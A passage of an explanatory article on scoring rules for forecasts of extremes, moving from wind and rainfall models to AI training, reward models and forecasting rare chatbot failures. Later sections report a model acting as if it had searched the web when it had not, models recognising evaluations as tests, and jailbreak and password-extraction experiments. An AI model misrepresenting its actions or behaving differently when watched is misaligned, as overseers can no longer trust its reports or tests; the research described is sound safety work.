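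The team tested the penalty on wind forecasts for the same 124 stations, now 72 hours ahead, with a threshold of 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile. The models were a simple formula that adjusts a truncated normal distribution, a neural network that does the same more flexibly, and a generative network that turns random numbers into 250 possible wind speeds. They trained each kind of network 100 times from different random starts.

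The 100 networks of each kind had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their calibration above 12.5 m/s differed greatly. Some of the truncated normal networks were reasonably reliable there, and others were severely wrong. All 100 generative networks were miscalibrated there, so greater flexibility didn't solve the problem. Because only chance in training separated the good networks from the bad, this is direct evidence that forecasters can learn little about the tail from a good CRPS.

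The table shows how adding either the tail penalty or the threshold-weighted CRPS with *γ* = 5 changed each measure, relative to training on the CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added to the loss | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Tail penalty | −4.77% | −1.16% | −187% | **+65%** |
| Formula | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
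| Truncated normal network | Tail penalty | −0.12% | −0.73% | −16% | +2% |
| Truncated normal network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10% | **+49%** |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −0.98% | −2.03% | −42% | **+57%** |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1% | +49% |

The formula's overall calibration was good to begin with, so the 187% worsening was smaller in absolute terms than the gain in the tail. Even so, the threshold-weighted CRPS seems to offer the better trade-off. It improved tail calibration by 45 to 49% in all three models and worsened the overall CRPS by at most 0.15%. The tail penalty improved tail calibration more in two of the models, but it did more harm to overall performance and made even the threshold-weighted CRPS worse. The comparison isn't exact, because *γ* = 5 doesn't represent the same emphasis in the two losses.

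The penalty improved the truncated normal networks only a little on average, but its effect varied widely. It helped most where the tail was badly calibrated and sometimes did slight harm where the tail was already well calibrated. It also made the networks more alike, which is useful to a weather service that trains only one.

Penalizing overall miscalibration is no substitute, because in the truncated normal networks it improved overall calibration by 41% but made tail calibration 59% worse. All these tests used small models that correct wind forecasts from an existing ensemble, and a threshold that the wind exceeds about one time in forty. The team says a shortage of data ruled out higher thresholds.

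### Too wide or too narrow

When a model can't match the true distribution, its forecasts may be too wide or too narrow. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that if one forecast is too wide by some factor and another is too narrow by the same factor, the narrow one always has the better expected CRPS.

A forecast that is too wide by a factor of two worsens the expected CRPS exactly twice as much as one that is too narrow by a factor of two. This follows from two properties of the excess, which is the amount by which a wrong forecast worsens the expected CRPS. Swapping the forecast and the truth leaves the excess unchanged, and halving every value halves it, because it is measured in the units of the outcome. A forecast with a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore has the same excess as a forecast of 1 when the truth is 2. Halving every value in the latter case gives a forecast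 of ½ when the truth is 1, with half the excess.

For normal distributions, the logarithmic score reverses the order:

| Standard deviation of the forecast (truth is 1) | Excess CRPS | Excess logarithmic score | Stated chance of the 1% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | **0.046** | 0.81 | about 1 in 600,000 |
| 2 | 0.092 | **0.32** | 12% |

This matters for extremes because, as the last column shows, the forecast with the better CRPS gives almost no probability to an event that happens once in a hundred times. The logarithmic score also favours the wide forecast for several other families, including the exponential and Laplace distributions, but it favours the narrow forecast for the inverse gamma distribution and neither for the Cauchy.

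The same pattern appears in real forecasts. Among ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in the United States, the four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. For summer temperature maximums from each of 30 climate models, distributions that were too narrow scored better under the CRPS than distributions that were too wide to the same degree, but worse under the logarithmic score.

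Weighting the CRPS towards high values doesn't remove the problem. With a weight that grows in proportion to the outcome, the score penalizes a forecast four times as much for being too wide by a factor of two as for being too narrow by the same factor. It also penalizes a forecast more for being too high than for being too low by the same amount. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting makes the CRPS penalize both kinds of error evenly.

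This result compares two wrong forecasts when the truth is fixed, so it doesn't imply that training on the CRPS must produce forecasts that are too narrow. The same paper shows for exponential distributions that if the true spread is as likely to double as to halve after training, the best response can be to widen the forecast, even under the CRPS. WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS, gave nearly the right total probability to record heat. With enough data and flexibility, a model can come close enough to the truth that the asymmetry has little effect, at least for temperature.

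The logarithmic score isn't an easy replacement either. On the British wind data, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues found that models trained on it did worse than CRPS-trained models on both the ordinary and the threshold-weighted CRPS. But CRPS-trained models should have an advantage on those measures, so the test doesn't show which loss gives better warnings.

### What no score can establish

No proper score can assess certain features of the far end of a distribution, such as the highest possible value or the rate at which probabilities shrink beyond all observed data (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019, *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*). If a forecaster mixes even a tiny share of a longer-tailed distribution into a shorter-tailed one, these features of the mixture come from the longer-tailed one.

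A proper score, by contrast, changes only gradually. Let *S*(*F*, *G*) be the expected score of a forecast *F* when the truth is *G*. If the forecaster mixes a share *λ* of *F* into the true distribution *G*, Brehmer and Strokorb show that the expected score worsens by at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[S(G,F) - S(F,F)\right]$$

This shrinks to zero as *λ* does, while the tail keeps its new character. Suppose a forecaster adds a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 mm of rain to the true distribution for the town. The highest possible rainfall rises from 200 to 1,000 mm, but the expected CRPS worsens by only about a billionth of a millimetre. No realistic archive would be large enough to detect the difference. The theorem covers every proper score, so weighting the extremes or switching to the logarithmic score doesn't avoid the problem.

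The theorem has limited importance for the town because it doesn't apply to the chance of more than 100 mm or to the 99th percentile. Both have losses that reward the right answer. The average of the worst few percent of outcomes has no consistent loss of its own, but it has one if the forecaster also reports the matching percentile. The theorem does apply if an engineer asks how high the water could ever get.

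Wessel, Ferro and colleagues doubt that the result has conclusive practical implications, since statisticians routinely fit the tails of distributions by minimizing proper scores. They simulated 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution and one with a long tail, then tried to estimate the centre of the normal part and the length of the tail. The ordinary CRPS estimated the centre well but could not identify the tail length, while the threshold-weighted CRPS estimated the tail length fairly precisely but gave little information about the centre.

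The simulation and the theorem are compatible. In the simulation, the researchers specified the tail's family, leaving only one number to estimate, and values within the range of the data were enough to determine it. Brehmer and Strokorb allow the forecast to take any form beyond that range. Forecasts of events far more extreme than any in the archive therefore depend on an assumption about the tail's shape, which a good score on past weather can't confirm.

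## What carries over to the training of other AI systems

Training on squared error pushes a network toward predicting the conditional mean, whether the target is tomorrow's rainfall or the reward from a robot's next move. How much harm this does depends on how people use the prediction.

### Value functions

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns from rewards which actions work well. Many agents use a value function, which estimates the return, or total reward, that follows an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the value that standard Q-learning estimates as

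$$Q(s,a) = \mathrm{E}[G \mid s, a]$$

Here *G* is the return, *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. Developers commonly fit *Q* by squared error, so it is the closest match to a deterministic weather forecast.

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. The long one always earns 9 points. The short one earns 12 points on 98% of trips, but on the other 2% the robot crashes and loses 88. The short route averages 0.98 × 12 − 0.02 × 88 = 10 points, so an agent that maximizes average return takes it.

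That may be the right choice, because the robot's numbers are payoffs rather than millimetres of rain. A network trained on squared error to predict the town's flood damage instead of its rainfall would have predicted 50,000, which is the figure the town needs to compare with the 10,000 cost of its barrier.

Training for the highest average return makes sense if the rewards reflect the full value of every outcome and the owner cares only about the total over many trips. Over 1,000 trips, the short route earns about 10,000 points after subtracting crash losses, and it beats the long route about 98% of the time. But the average is the wrong target if one crash could bankrupt the owner or kill someone and the 88-point loss doesn't reflect that.

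### Training on the worst outcomes

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of returns. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with the random return *Z*, which satisfies

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

The return from now on has the same distribution as the next reward *R* plus *γ* times the return from the next situation and action, where *γ* is the discount factor. Earlier researchers had mostly used return distributions for special purposes such as avoiding risk. Bellemare and colleagues argued that they matter for learning in general, and achieved the best results of the time on a set of Atari games. Their agent still chose the action with the highest mean return, so learning a distribution does not by itself make an agent cautious.

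A cautious agent can instead maximize the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction *α* of outcomes. For the short route, the worst 5% of trips are all the crashes (2% of trips) and some ordinary trips (3%), so their average return is (0.02 × (−88) + 0.03 × 12) / 0.05 = −28.

| Route | Average of all trips | Worst 50% | Worst 5% | Worst 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
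| Short | **10** | 8 | −28 | −88 |
| Long | 9 | **9** | **9** | **9** |

The short route wins only if *α* is above two-thirds.

CVaR also equals the ordinary average under a worst-case change to the probabilities, as *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. At *α* = 5%, no outcome can become more than 20 times as likely, so crashes can rise from 2% of trips to at most 40%, which again gives the short route an average of −28. An agent trained to maximize CVaR therefore has some protection if its developers underestimated the crash rate. The −28 is not a forecast of what a trip will earn, because the changed probabilities distort it much as outcome-based weights distorted weather forecasts, but an agent choosing a route may benefit from the distortion.

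Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's judgments and then adjust a chatbot so that its responses score highly. If they only limit the average harm, very safe responses can offset a few terrible ones. Liu and colleagues instead maximize the average reward *Z* of the worst responses to each prompt, using an equivalent formula:

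$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{E}[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)]\right\}$$

The best *η* is the threshold below which the worst share *α* of rewards falls, so training learns the threshold along with the responses.

No single *α* suits every use. Medical advice may call for a low *α*, while in creative writing too much caution makes responses less useful. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one model that takes *α* as an input, and it closely matched models trained separately for each value. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters.

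CVaR training needs a lot of data. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), a common method updates the agent using only the worst share *α* of its sampled attempts, so when *α* is 5% it ignores 95 of every 100. If 2% of trips end in a crash, 13% of batches of 100 trips contain no crash. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same problem in chatbots that rarely produce bad responses, and addresses it by training a second sampler to find such responses more often.

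### When raters disagree

Reward models also reduce varied judgments to one score, but usually not by squared error. Developers show people two responses and record which one they prefer. The standard model gives each response a score *u* and assumes that people prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to using the logarithmic score on comparisons.

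Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models trained on choices that depend on something the model can't observe, such as who the rater was. They proved that the model's scores then rank responses by the Borda count, a voting rule based on the average probability that a response beats another one. Training with squared error on numerical ratings would instead give the average rating.

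Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Including information about grants for low-income students is worth −1 to 80% of raters and 50 to the other 20%, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The average value of including it is 9.2, so a model trained on ratings with squared error would include it. In a direct comparison, 80% of raters vote against it, and the vote would be the same if the information were worth 5,000 to the other 20%. The comparison loss doesn't depend on the size of a rare benefit or harm, just as the median didn't depend on the size of the flood.

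Squared error would therefore be an improvement in this case, but it needs numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone are not always enough to recover the ranking by average value. The two methods give the same ranking when the disagreement follows the same pattern for every response.

Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of scores. To test it, the team used a public dataset in which half the comparisons asked which response was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. The data given to the reward models did not show which question the raters had answered. The team then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

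| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | **72.6%** |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | **3.7%** | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible distribution, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
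| Flexible distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of scores helped only when the team ranked responses by its lower end. When they ranked responses by the mean, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The 1st percentile worked better because a response that is very helpful but also very harmful gets high scores for helpfulness and low scores for harmlessness, and the 1st percentile reflects the low scores. The team tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

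The spread of scores represents disagreement between standards, not uncertainty about a future event. A weather service can check its 99th-percentile forecasts by counting how often the temperature exceeds them, but no later observation can show whether the estimated 1st percentile of a response's value was right.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Developers first train language models with the logarithmic score on the next word or word fragment. This score rewards predicting the full distribution, so the models don't average possible outcomes into one forecast as deterministic weather models do. But training still averages the loss over a vast number of inputs, so terrible behaviour on a very rare input barely affects the average. Similarly, FourCastNet's usual scores hardly changed when it lost the ability to forecast the strongest cyclones.

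High averages also make finished models hard to compare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two success rates, 99.9% and 99.999%. Both look nearly perfect, but a model with the first rate fails 100 times as often as a model with the second.

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when average performance is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if a few decisions can never matter much on their own, so that people care only about average behaviour over a long period. Developers must also be able to collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. The system may then do badly when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before much harm adds up.

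More formally, he compares the system with one that does what its developers intend. Over *T* decisions, the goal is to keep the total shortfall to the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

where *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost and *k* is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The shortfall per decision shrinks as *T* grows. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, though, *ρk* may be larger than everything at stake, and the formula guarantees nothing. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as a separate problem.

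Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simple (convex) losses, but Christiano only argues that something similar should hold for neural networks. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to great harm if people don't understand what the system is doing.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A company may test a chatbot on thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast the worst failures from the small test. The same query can produce different responses, so a query that got a harmless response in the test may still have a small chance *p* of producing a harmful one. They call *p* the query's elicitation probability.

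They convert each probability to a score *ψ* and look at *S*(*ψ*), the share of queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share often falls along a nearly straight line:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The forecast extends a line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 1 in 1,600 chance of a harmful response, which is a score of −2, and the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries. The line then rises by 1.5 between 1,000 and a million queries, so the forecast score for the riskiest of a million is −0.5, or a chance of about 19%.

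Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Anthropic's models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of success for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

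The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. As with the CRPS and wind forecasts, a good fit to ordinary cases was little evidence of accuracy in the tail. The first method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and the team did not try it on deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test.

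Results were less encouraging in a 2026 follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which applied the method to real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. The forecast of the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models. Real prompts may be more varied than the ones Jones and colleagues generated, and the forecast fails badly when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast the rare scores well.

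Other researchers have tried to measure rare failures more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare harmful responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling needs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't require finding the inputs that cause a catastrophe, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

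### Checking forecasts of an AI system's behaviour

OpenAI's deployment simulation is closer to how weather services check their forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, generated new responses with a model OpenAI had not yet released, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They later compared these rates with those observed after release.

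OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 12 of 13 times, against 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

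OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

These checks are harder than checking weather forecasts, for reasons unrelated to the loss. A weather service compares its forecasts every day with outcomes the forecasts do not influence. An AI system's actions change what happens next, and a more capable model can change what users ask for, so past conversations become a worse guide to future ones. The worst cases may never have occurred in any test or deployment.

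A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations and about 5% of simulated ones.

Developers can also change the system itself to make its failures easier to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to reduce the error of the straight-line forecast. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a rare kind of prompt was unusually good at extracting it. In another, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps. The training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14, and also lowered the worst-case risk.

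Without a safeguard, the same approach can make a model more dangerous, because training can make a forecast come true, which a weather forecaster cannot do. In one version of the password experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by using only the corrections to each prompt's score that would lower that prompt's risk.

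### Rules for specifying an objective

Before choosing a loss, developers should decide which functional they want, such as the mean or the median, and which quantity it should summarise. The town needs the mean damage rather than the mean rainfall. A developer who wants the average rating should not use the standard comparison loss, because that loss produces a Borda count.

They should also keep the distribution until someone has to make a decision, because users of a chatbot may need different levels of caution, just as the town and the shopkeeper needed different percentiles. Keeping the distribution is not enough, since the distributional reward models became safer only when the team used it to rank responses by a low percentile.

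Evaluators should fix tests of extremes in advance, because otherwise they can choose whichever definition of an extreme favours their model. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions, hypotheses and scoring rule, and froze the final predictions before looking at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the figures for the methods they were comparing against. Correcting them raised the *p*-value from 0.006 to 0.047, which weakened the evidence that simulation beat the difficult prompts. Readers can see this change because the original analysis is on record.

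Finally, evaluators should report misses and false alarms separately. The ranking of HRES and the AI models on weather records depended on how a score weighted the two. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found the same problem in estimates of very small failure probabilities. If the true chance is one in a million, the squared-error penalty for an estimate ten times too high is 100 times the penalty for one ten times too low. They propose a family of proper scoring rules with an adjustable balance between the two errors. At one setting, the low estimate receives nearly five times the penalty of the high one.

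As with the asymmetric score for economic forecasts, the relative weight given to underestimates and overestimates affects only the ranking of imperfect methods. In tests on small language models, the paper's own method often did best when the two errors counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tended to overestimate the risk could do better.
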